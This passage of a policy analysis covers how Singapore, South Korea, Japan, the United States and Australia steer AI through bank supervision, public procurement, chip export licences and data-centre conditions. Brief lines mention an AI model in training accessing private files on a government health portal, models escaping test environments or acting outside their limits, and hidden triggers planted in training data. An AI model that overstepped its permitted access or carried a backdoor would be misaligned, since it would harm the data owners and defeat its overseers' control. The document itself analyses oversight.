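MAS's instruments differ in legal force. A notice binds a whole class of firms, and breaching one is a criminal offence. Guidelines set out principles or best practice, and Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaching them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. But MAS may consider how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

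According to Baker McKenzie, MAS can also require a firm to fix a specific weakness, and where an outside supplier is involved it may tell the firm to change the arrangement, find an alternative or bring the work back in-house. MAS can also issue a directive, which legally binds the firm that receives it, so a guideline can lead to a binding order against one bank while remaining optional for the others.

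MAS doesn't publish its risk ratings of individual firms, so it's hard to know how much a poor record on AI would cost a bank. Its treatment of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, gives some idea of what it can do. After a long outage of DBS's digital services in November 2021, MAS made the bank hold about S$930 million in additional capital. It raised the total to about S$1.6 billion after more outages in 2023, then barred the bank from non-essential IT changes for six months. Unlike a fine, the extra capital stays with the bank, but the bank can't use it to support new lending. Assuming, purely for illustration, that DBS could otherwise have earned five percentage points more on the first S$930 million, the requirement cost it about S$47 million a year.

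DBS's failures were outages that customers noticed, and MAS has binding rules on those. An incomplete list of AI systems is unlikely to bring the same response. Still, a bank can't be sure how its supervisor will react, and Parrillo found that American bank examiners get much of their influence from the same uncertainty.

### From fairness principles to risk management

MAS first published principles for AI in finance in 2018. These voluntary principles covered fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). One of them is that a bank should be able to justify using a personal attribute such as age in an automated decision. Over the next few years, MAS worked with banks and insurers on ways to test whether AI systems met the principles. In 2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed their AI models and published the good practices it had found.

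On November 13, 2025, MAS proposed a fuller set of guidelines. Verdantix's *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry* describes them as built on the FEAT principles. Concerns had widened by then, and Hogan Lovells lists false answers, security vulnerabilities and infringements of personal data among the risks behind the proposal.

The guidelines are now final but do not apply yet. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, gives two dates, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* sets out which requirements belong to each:

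| Date | Sections | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight by the board and senior management; systems for managing AI risk |
| October 7, 2028 | 5 and 6 | Controls over the life cycle of an AI system; staff skills and technical capacity |

They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

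### What MAS expects firms to do

Most of the available detail comes from law firms' accounts of the November 2025 draft, and MAS may have changed some of it since. In the draft, a firm first identifies where it uses AI and records each use in an inventory. It then rates each use on the impact if the system goes wrong, how complex the system is, and how far the firm relies on it. A tool that summarises internal meetings would probably rate low on impact, while a model that decides who gets a loan would rate high, especially if no employee reviews its decisions.

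Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) says that evaluation and testing should be proportionate to the risk rating of each use, and that firms need staff with the right skills and infrastructure that can run AI securely. Monitoring continues after launch because an AI system's performance can change over time, and it includes arrangements for responding to incidents.

MAS set no pass marks like those in China's filing standard. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but predicted that it would still require major compliance work. An examiner can easily check that an inventory exists, but whether the bank rated a chatbot correctly is a matter of opinion, and in practice the examiner's opinion prevails.

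From October 2027 a bank should know which of its AI systems are riskiest, but MAS does not expect the bank's testing and monitoring to meet the guidelines until a year later. Older rules on technology risk apply in the meantime.

### A bank buys a customer assistant

Suppose a mid-sized bank in Singapore wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions and blocks lost cards. A local software company builds it on a frontier model from an American developer. The bank enters the chatbot in its AI inventory and rates its risk as high, because a wrong answer could cost a customer money and no employee sees the answer first.

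The final guidelines hold banks responsible for AI that others develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank therefore can't rely on the developer's reputation. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* reports that, under the draft, a firm should test a supplier's AI for the firm's intended use, including with the firm's own data.

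The bank tests 500 questions from its call-centre records and finds no seriously wrong answers. A sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.6% (at 95% confidence). At 200,000 conversations a month, that could mean about 1,200 seriously wrong answers. The bank might test several thousand more questions, or send anything about loans to its staff. It can do all of this without talking to the developer.

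Other questions have to leave the bank:

| What the bank wants to know | Who can answer | What the bank can do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant answer our customers correctly? | The bank | It can test this itself |
| What did the developer test, and what are the model's known weaknesses? | The developer | Run additional tests of its own |
| Will we hear before the model changes? | The developer, through the software company | Retest at regular intervals |
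| Can we or our auditors inspect the supplier? | The software company, and the developer if its contract allows | Rely on outside audit reports, or choose another supplier |
| What happens if the model is withdrawn? | The bank | Keep a second model ready |

Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026 after an American directive aimed at foreign nationals, which would have cut off Singaporean banks. In its draft guidelines, MAS asked firms to plan for such contingencies and to consider concentration risk, the danger of depending on too few suppliers. A bank can keep a backup model, but it can't do much if every other bank has chosen the same one. MAS could spot that by comparing the banks' inventories.

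The bank puts its questions to suppliers through its contracts. The draft called for firms to update these contracts with terms such as audit rights and notification when a supplier introduces AI. The bank can ask the software company to pass those terms on to the developer, as an American contractor does with a flow-down clause.

Incident reporting shows how this can work. Under a binding notice on technology risk, a bank must tell MAS within one hour of discovering a severe system failure or security incident. The developer has no duty to report to MAS, but the deadline gives the bank good reason to insist that its suppliers report faults quickly, and the software company then has reason to ask the same of the developer.

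The developer may still refuse. A bank that spends a few million dollars a year has little influence over a company with tens of billions in revenue, so the pressure comes from many banks asking for the same thing. If a standard package of test results and contract terms cost the developer S$2 million to prepare, and each bank brought in S$500,000 of profit, the developer would come out ahead if the package saved more than four contracts. That assumes the banks would otherwise leave, but the draft let them make up for a supplier's inadequate disclosure with additional testing. This is sensible for a bank that might otherwise have no usable supplier, but the bank then pays for testing it needs because the developer disclosed too little.

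Additional testing also can't replace everything the developer knows. It can uncover wrong answers about fees, but it is unlikely to uncover a hidden trigger planted in the training data, and it doesn't show how well the developer protects its model weights.

If the bank's own efforts fall short, MAS's outsourcing guidelines say it may contact foreign regulators of the bank or its service provider about their willingness to cooperate in supervising the risks. This works well when the supplier has a regulator much like MAS, but no federal regulator supervises American model developers in that way.

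No step in this process requires the bank to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or whether it has escaped from a test environment. A cautious bank might ask about the second, since an assistant that acts outside its limits could damage the bank's systems. But a bank manages risks to itself and its customers, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. MAS can't delay a model's release and can at most stop Singapore's financial firms from using it.

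Hacking is a partial exception. Tan reports that in July 2026 MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore set up a taskforce on the cyber and technology risks of frontier models. It aims to make the financial sector more resilient, which helps a bank if attackers use a frontier model against it, whether or not the bank is a customer of the model's developer.

### What the industry asked for and what it got

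The public consultation closed on January 31, 2026. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA 2026) strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. MAS later reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk, though this is its own summary, and firms seldom object to rules that leave the details to them. Costs were more contentious, and Verdantix, a research consultancy, warned that some firms might find the requirements difficult and expensive.

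MAS kept the approach and gave firms more time. It had first proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Stephenson Harwood. In the final version, the expectations on testing, monitoring and staff skills start after 24 months. MAS also plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what additional guidance on AI agents would be useful.

Much of the practical detail came from the industry. A consortium of 24 firms, including banks and insurers, developed a toolkit with a handbook and case studies. MAS released it on March 20, 2026, more than six months before the guidelines were final. Four days later, a committee of the bank association published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

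Neither handbook is binding, but a bank that wants to know what "proportionate" testing looks like will naturally turn to them, and so might an examiner. A small payment company could then find itself compared with practices that large banks described from their own experience. Proportionality is supposed to prevent this, and Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profile. How well that protects a small firm depends on the examiner. MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010) lists both room for supervisors' judgement and the clarity of rules among the things to weigh in regulating, though more room for judgement usually means less clarity.

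### AI Verify and the general frameworks

Outside finance, Singapore publishes similar advice, but without a supervisor to check whether companies follow it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, issued a model framework for AI governance in 2019 and revised it in 2020. A version for generative AI followed in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. All are voluntary, and companies can operate in Singapore without adopting them.

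AI Verify, which IMDA launched as a pilot in 2022, is a testing toolkit meant to help companies back up their claims about their AI. It combines software tests, such as whether a model treats groups of people differently, with a checklist on how the company manages the system. It produces a report with no pass mark, and IMDA doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe. The original software was built for conventional models that classify or predict, so IMDA added a separate tool for large language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

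Under the earlier rule for when a firm gives in, an online retailer has little incentive to use AI Verify. It loses no government sales by ignoring the toolkit and risks no supervisor's displeasure, so G and F are close to zero. It will run the tests only if S, the value of the report to its customers, exceeds the cost. S could be considerable for a company that sells to banks. A software supplier could give a bank its AI Verify results as part of the evidence the bank needs for MAS, and the toolkit would then benefit from MAS's power over banks, which IMDA lacks.

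IMDA also has an interest in financial rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on sound practices for AI in finance, and several answers in IMDA's *Response to Consultation* refer to the agency's comments on AI agents.

There is little evidence on uptake. IMDA said that the 2022 pilot had attracted interest from more than 50 companies. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to develop the tools, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Companies chose whether to take part, and those most confident in their systems were probably the most likely to do so. Neither figure shows how many products companies have tested since, or whether any company withheld a product because of the results.

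## South Korea and Japan: preference in public purchasing

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires public bodies to give priority to certain AI products that have been certified or assessed. Sellers may skip both steps, but the preference is meant to give them a reason to complete them. By contrast, an online retailer in Singapore can ignore AI Verify because no public buyer or supervisor expects its test report. Japan's AI law has no such purchasing preference, and its government instead gives officials checklists to use when they buy generative AI.

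### Three preferences in one Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act supports research, start-ups and data centres, and also sets safety rules. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 widened the support for public purchasing. The article numbers below match the official contents list of the amended Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers.

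| Article | Purchases it covers | Products that get priority | What the seller has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16(3) | Products and services in general | Those officially confirmed to use AI | Nothing, but it can apply for a certificate |
| 30 | High-impact AI | Those that have undergone verification or certification | Make efforts to obtain it |
| 35 | High-impact AI | Those that have undergone an impact assessment | Make efforts to carry one out |

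"High-impact" AI can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and is used in an area the Act lists. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas include medical devices, drinking water, hiring, lending, the assessment of schoolchildren, and decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service. An AI system that screens benefit claims would therefore probably count, while a tool that summarises an agency's meetings probably would not, even if both run on the same model.

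The Act places a stronger duty on public buyers than on sellers. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a company offering high-impact AI "must make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights in advance, while public bodies "must prioritize" products that have been assessed. A seller that considered an assessment and decided it was too expensive could argue that it had made an effort and so had broken no firm rule, but it could still lose a sale to a public body.

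How likely that is depends on how much weight officials give the preference. The preference is a discriminator, a factor that improves a bidder's chances without being required, and neither article assigns it points. Priority doesn't oblige an agency to buy the assessed product if another is cheaper or better.

Suppose an assessment costs 30 million won and a contract would bring a profit of 300 million won. If the assessment has no other benefit, it pays for itself only if it raises the company's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, or by more than two points in each of five similar tenders. Without a published weight for the preference, the seller has to guess how much the assessment would raise its chances.

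Sellers are also somewhat unsure which products count as high-impact. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported that the government's November 2025 draft decree included a 30-day procedure for confirming a product's status. Six months after the Act took effect, companies were still raising concerns about the criteria, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

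Sellers are responsible for impact assessments under Article 35. One existing option for certification is the voluntary trust certificate from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body. TTA gave its first certificate for AI governance to the Gyeonggi provincial government, according to Digital Today. It reviewed the province against an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The review may make Gyeonggi a more careful buyer, but other agencies can't use it to determine which products are safe.

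### A certificate that a product uses AI

The preference in Article 16(3) is much easier to apply because the government has set up a procedure for it. Under the amended decree, public bodies give priority to products that KOSA, a statutory industry association, has confirmed to use AI, and to any others that the ministry names, as the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains. KOSA takes applications, and TTA carries out the technical review. The process takes up to 45 days.

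Reviewers assess whether the product learns or makes inferences and how much AI contributes to its functions, according to iNews24's *라온시큐어 '원쉴드', AI 제품·서비스 확인서 획득* (2026). This should weed out ordinary software with an AI label. But Bang Seok-ho, who heads the AI industry centre at the law firm Lin, told a seminar in September 2026 that the certificate guarantees neither safety nor reliability, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만* (2026).

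The certificate does have commercial value, though. A company can use it in place of some technical evidence or proof of past deliveries, and it adds 1.5 points to the technical score in some reviews of bidders. If the pass mark were 85, for example, those points would be enough for a company that otherwise scored 84 but not for one that scored 83. The government has also reduced the number of competing suppliers required for one kind of catalogue contract from three to two.

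Shin & Kim predicted in May that the certificate would become a key requirement in public purchasing. Companies have been quick to advertise it. 42Maru, which makes a compact language model and a document-search tool, obtained confirmation for both, according to ZDNet Korea's *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (2026). RaonSecure received a certificate in October for a product that blocks data leaks and malicious prompts, and said it would use the certificate to sell more to public bodies and financial firms. These announcements come from successful applicants, so they don't show how many companies applied or failed.

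The preference for products that contain AI has a set procedure and a stated bonus, while the two that reward certification and assessment have no comparable scoring rule. A company with a limited budget for paperwork would therefore sensibly get the AI certificate first.

Another provision may make officials less careful. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reports that, under the Act, officials are not liable for losses from buying or using AI unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The aim is to stop fear of blame from slowing adoption. Tillipman expects the same fear to push American officials towards models that the government has tested. Korean officials have less to fear, so they may feel less pressure to choose tested models.

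Bang also pointed out that AI products keep changing after delivery. He said buyers and sellers should settle who pays for updates and who is responsible if an update leads to a security breach. An impact assessment can also become outdated if the supplier replaces the model it describes. The priority for AI products does not, in principle, extend to defence purchasing, so a military buyer wouldn't have to apply it.

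### Safety duties above a computing threshold

The Act's binding safety duties apply whether or not a developer sells to the government. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold set by the decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on what they have done. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model could fall under the European safety rules but not Article 32.

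ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critical review from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that computing power is a poor predictor of risk. It would drop the computing threshold and have South Korea's AI safety institute test systems after release, monitor failures and publish the findings. A small model can indeed be dangerous and a large one fairly harmless. But a regulator can learn before release how much computing a developer used, whereas testing afterwards comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a weapon. The Assembly could keep the threshold and still let the institute do its testing.

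The penalties are light. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to disclose that they use AI, to appoint a local representative where the Act requires one, or to obey a corrective order. These duties already apply, but the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year on fines, which would last until late January 2027 if it runs from the day the Act took effect.

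For a frontier developer, $20,000 is trivial, so the expected cost of refusing (F in the earlier rule for when a firm gives in) must come mostly from the ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation, and from the publicity that would follow.

### What Korean buyers have done so far

ZDNet Korea's account of the purchasing changes in September mentions no tender in which a bidder received priority for a safety certificate or an impact assessment. There are probably few such tenders so far. Public AI projects can take four years to get from planning to the main contract (최, 2026, *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*), so agencies probably planned most of this year's purchases before the Act took effect.

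A second law, the Public AI Act, could make the preference easier to track. It has governed public bodies' use of AI since August 28, 2026. *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련* (강, 2026) reports that 1,091 ministries, local governments, education offices and other public bodies must publish lists of their AI services every year, starting this December. The lists will cover services the bodies built, bought or subscribed to, and will name the models. In November, the interior ministry was still preparing the law's own impact assessment scheme.

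If the lists are complete, researchers could pick out the services that look high-impact and ask each agency whether the supplier had carried out an assessment. The answers wouldn't show whether an assessment had won the contract, but if few suppliers had done one, that would show the preference was having little effect.

### Japan's cooperation law

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The bill describes AI as a foundation for the country's economic and social development. Its four chapters cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters, and it has no chapter on penalties. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice, but it can't fine a company under the Act for ignoring either.

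Japan's advice is mostly in the AI Guidelines for Business, which its economy and communications ministries published in April 2024. The guidelines cover safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency for companies that develop, provide or use AI. They are voluntary. A company that ignores them and has no government customers risks criticism and perhaps questions from officials.

### The buyer's checklist

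Public purchasing gives some of this advice more force. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy, issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. It instructs officials but is not a law for companies. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and officials use checklists when they choose a supplier and draw up the contract.

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about pensions. Officials first judge the project's risk by looking at who will use the system, what kind of work it will do, whether it handles confidential or personal data, and whether an official reviews its answers before anyone relies on them. A chatbot that answers the public directly would raise concerns about at least its users and the lack of official review, so the ministry would probably have to take the plan to a government advisory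 board.

Bidders then have to explain how they manage AI risks as a company and how the system deals with problems such as harmful answers, leaks of personal data and attacks. The contract checklist prompts officials to settle terms such as how the supplier may use the government's data. Once these points are in the specification and the contract, the winning bidder has a contractual duty to the ministry to meet them, though the guidelines they came from are still voluntary for everyone else.

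How useful the answers are depends on whether officials check them. American vendors also describe their own products under Section 508, and most agencies don't routinely verify those descriptions. A Japanese ministry can test a pension chatbot with real questions, but checking a statement about how the underlying model was trained would be much harder, especially if the bidder had bought the model from an American developer.

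### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

Frontier developers already answer some of the harder questions in voluntary international reports. In 2023 the G7, chaired by Japan, started the Hiroshima process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code covers the risks that models will help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or will copy themselves. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework in which developers describe how they follow the code. The OECD publishes their answers.

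Twenty organisations published the first reports that April, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. The Digital Agency issued its purchasing guideline a month later, so it can't explain much of this early participation, though some Japanese companies may have expected it.

The framework gives participants no formal privileges. The OECD doesn't grade the reports, so a developer can describe weak safeguards and still count as a full participant. Participants probably have a practical advantage in Japanese tenders because they have already written down much of what a ministry would want to know about their risk management. It is unclear whether officials give them any credit beyond that.

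A ministry could use the reports more deliberately by requiring bidders to supply the report for the model inside their product and explain any gaps. Ordinary purchases would then cover questions about weapons and hacking. This would add little work for the largest developers, which have already answered those questions. It would be more work for a small Japanese company that trains its own model, and officials might reasonably waive the requirement for models with modest abilities.

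### Statute or checklist?

The Korean preference has a firmer legal basis because only the National Assembly can repeal it, while Japanese officials can rewrite their guideline themselves. The Korean preference also applies to local governments and other public institutions, whereas the Japanese guideline is written for central ministries.

But Japan's checklist probably affects more individual purchases than South Korea's preference. If no bidder offers an assessed product, the preference has no effect, and the bidders learn that they can safely skip the assessment. A Japanese ministry using the checklist gets answers from every bidder, including those that would not have volunteered them. South Korea could fix this by giving assessments a stated number of points, as it has for the certificate that a product uses AI.

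Neither government has published evidence that its approach has made a product safer or led a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. The available figures don't show either effect. The twenty organisations that filed the first Hiroshima reports included large American developers that had little need of encouragement from a Japanese ministry. South Korea's figure of 1,091 public bodies is the number of buyers that must publish a list, not the number that have favoured an assessed product.

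## Approvals for chips and data centres in the United States and Australia

South Korea and Japan apply their preferences and checklists when a public body buys a finished AI product. Governments can also intervene earlier, because a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips, and a data centre with enough power and water to run them, before it has a product. The United States decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced American chips. Australia has promised priority to data centre projects that match its published expectations.

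### How conditions get into a chip licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, lists the chips that companies can't send to certain countries without a licence. The exporter, often the chip maker or a company that builds servers, names the buyer and the intended use in its application. Officials can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, and an exporter that breaks a condition risks penalties.

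The exporter can't secure a data centre in another country, so it makes the buyer promise to do so, much as a defence contractor passes terms on to its subcontractors. Even if no law requires a foreign data centre to screen its customers or control access to its servers, it may have to do both to get the chips.

Under a rule in force since January 15, 2026, BIS considers applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, if they meet strict requirements. It previously presumed that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists certifications that there is enough supply in the United States, independent testing in the United States, and safeguards covering who the customers are and who can use the chips remotely. The testing covers the hardware, not the AI that the buyer will train on it. Chips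 made abroad have to enter the United States for the test, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entry.

### Trusted data centres and the diffusion rule

An operator with room for 10,000 chips would lose about $10 million in rental income for each month it waited for a licence, assuming each chip would earn $2 an hour for 70% of the time. Ignoring running costs, the operator would gain from spending $20 million on extra security if that brought the licence more than two months sooner.

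In 2024 BIS introduced the data centre validated end user programme. Once an operator passes a review of its security and customers, suppliers can ship chips to it without a separate licence each time.

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone much further by extending tiered licensing to the whole world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to give those willing to accept certain safety and security measures access to the best American models and chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes baseline security obligations for trusted data centres, due to start in January 2026, and a new control on exporting the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The security baseline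 drew on FedRAMP, whose controls come from NIST, so even a foreign operator with no American government customers would have had to follow NIST's advice to become a trusted buyer.

In May 2025, eight months before that baseline was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which industry and allied governments had objected to. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

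Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with individual buyers, most visibly in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not specify those requirements in its announcement. Officials can fit negotiated terms to each buyer's risks, and the terms may well be stricter than a general baseline. But operators elsewhere can't read them and start building to the same standard, as they could have with the diffusion rule.

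### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

Licensing a chip's sale doesn't determine who will use it afterwards. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

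The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule may have created a second gap. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without licences. BIS had already published guidance on this, which its spokesperson said clarified licence requirements in place since 2023. Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres also did not have to stop using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance did not define the phrase.

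The rule of November 19, 2026 deals mainly with renting computing power. It partly keeps BIS's old position on cloud computing and applies the new requirement to the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The government's position is stronger than in June, when it treated the use of Anthropic's models as an export, because nobody disputes that shipping a chip is an export.

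"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure based on chip speed. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, a tiny share of the chips in a large AI data centre.

### An application from Malaysia

A Malaysian-owned operator wants 10,000 H200 chips for a new site in the state of Johor. Under the November rule, the process would look roughly like this:

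1. The server company that is selling the chips checks whether it needs a licence for the destination. It does, because the rule added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that require one, citing the risk that chips would be diverted. An American-owned operator next door would generally be exempt from this requirement, though its supplier would have to report the transaction.
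2. The operator traces the ownership of its customers. A start-up registered in Singapore, with a Chinese parent, plans to rent 500 chips, and a Chinese video company plans to rent 300. Together they would use about 12.6 million units, so the restriction on remote access applies too. At 750 chips they would stay just under the limit.
3. The operator checks its other sites. If the new data centre shares work and data with an older one as a single network, it has to add up the Chinese customers' use at both.
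4. BIS reviews the application. It could refuse, or require the operator to screen new customers, restrict access to the building and the network, and report regularly on who is using the chips.
5. The duty continues after delivery. If a Chinese customer later expands beyond the limit, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in the original sale.

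The supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these existing arrangements open to dispute.

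The operator in this example has to find out who owns its customers, but not what their models can do. The rule would treat a model the start-up trained to be very good at hacking the same as a translation tool trained on the same number of chips. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so officials have accepted that the use of the chips can matter as well as the user's nationality.

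### What Australia expects of data centre developers

Australia has no comparable control over chips, but it has land, renewable energy and a close alliance with the United States. On March 23, 2026, the Australian Government published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which sets out what it wants from companies that build there.

| Expectation | What developers should do |
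|---|---|
| National interest | Protect sensitive data, prepare for threats and disruption, limit physical and digital access, and engage with local communities |
| Energy | Add clean generation or storage to offset demand, pay their share of grid costs, and avoid pushing up prices |
| Water | Use efficient cooling and, where possible, non-drinking water, and report on water use |
| Skills | Create secure, well-paid jobs and support apprenticeships |
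| Research and local capability | Give Australian start-ups, researchers and non-profits computing power on favourable terms |

None of the five expectations concerns the safety of AI models. The parts on access and data protection might make it harder to steal a model's weights, but they are general rules for running a data centre. In *Great expectations*, Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the expectations focus on the infrastructure rather than the AI systems running on it. They add that some of the expectations, such as paying connection costs, repeat existing law.

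The Australian government will give priority to data centre proposals that most closely match its expectations, and federal assessments will not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that don't match them. Technology Decisions' *Government announces Australian data centre expectations* (2026) reports that one aim is to speed up aligned projects. But the expectations set no time limit for assessing these projects and don't explain how officials will measure alignment. Industry groups broadly welcomed the expectations but warned that important details remained unresolved, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australian data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026).

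Faster federal assessment may not help much, because the states control development approvals. The Western Downs Digital Park, a Queensland project backed by Anthropic, cleared its federal check on November 25. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reports that the local council's decision is holding up the project. In the earlier rule for when a firm gives in, F is what the firm expects to lose by refusing. Here F is at most the delay from a lower place in the federal queue, and it could be close to zero for a developer that expects to wait longer for the council anyway.

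### From expectations to mandatory standards

On July 15 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national AI standards meant to speed up approvals and make it simpler to verify that projects comply with "energy, water, safety and other requirements" (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) interprets the speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

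The states soon limited what those conditions could be. In August Albanese made concessions on his renewable energy plan for data centres, and Queensland and the Northern Territory claimed victory, as Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reported. In September the prime minister's department (PM&C) published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), which promises that the standards will complement state planning processes and not duplicate them.

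The paper sets out requirements for all large data centres on energy, water, costs to consumers, community engagement and skills. It lists separate conditions for AI training on security and safety, local research, and protection for writers and artists. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) also lists frontier model safety among the subjects of the consultation. A developer that wanted to train a model in Australia could therefore face safety conditions. But the standards are still proposals, and Pinsent Masons expects the government to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

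### Model evaluations and incident reports

Neither the American chip rules nor Australia's March expectations require a developer to have its models evaluated for dangerous abilities or to report incidents involving them. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so some may contain such a condition, but no government is publicly known to have imposed one. The closest American case is the June letter to Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict access to the company's models rather than to chips. Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to its models to get the restrictions lifted.

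Australia already has another route for testing models, through joint exercises with other countries and memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, according to the Australian Government's *AI safety science*. Those agreements did not bring prompt warning when, in June 2026, an OpenAI model still in training got into private files on a government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a general email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

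On November 10 Albanese announced legislation that would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

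A law of this kind would address a breach like the one in June better than a condition on data centres would. The model reached the portal over the internet, and a developer can cause the same harm from a data centre in Texas. A condition on Australian data centres would cover only the companies that chose to train in Australia, and might lead some of them to train elsewhere.

Other proposals would attach different conditions to building data centres in Australia. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends allowing American data centre construction only if Australia receives commitments that it can use frontier models. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a training permit that would combine a fee, compliance with the data centre expectations and "other conditions of national interest". In return,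 developers would get legal certainty on copyright and help connecting to power sooner. Safety tests could be one of those conditions, and a developer might readily accept them to resolve its copyright problem. But the conditions would compete with one another, and a government that badly wants investment may give up the safety tests first.

### Computing power as a point of control

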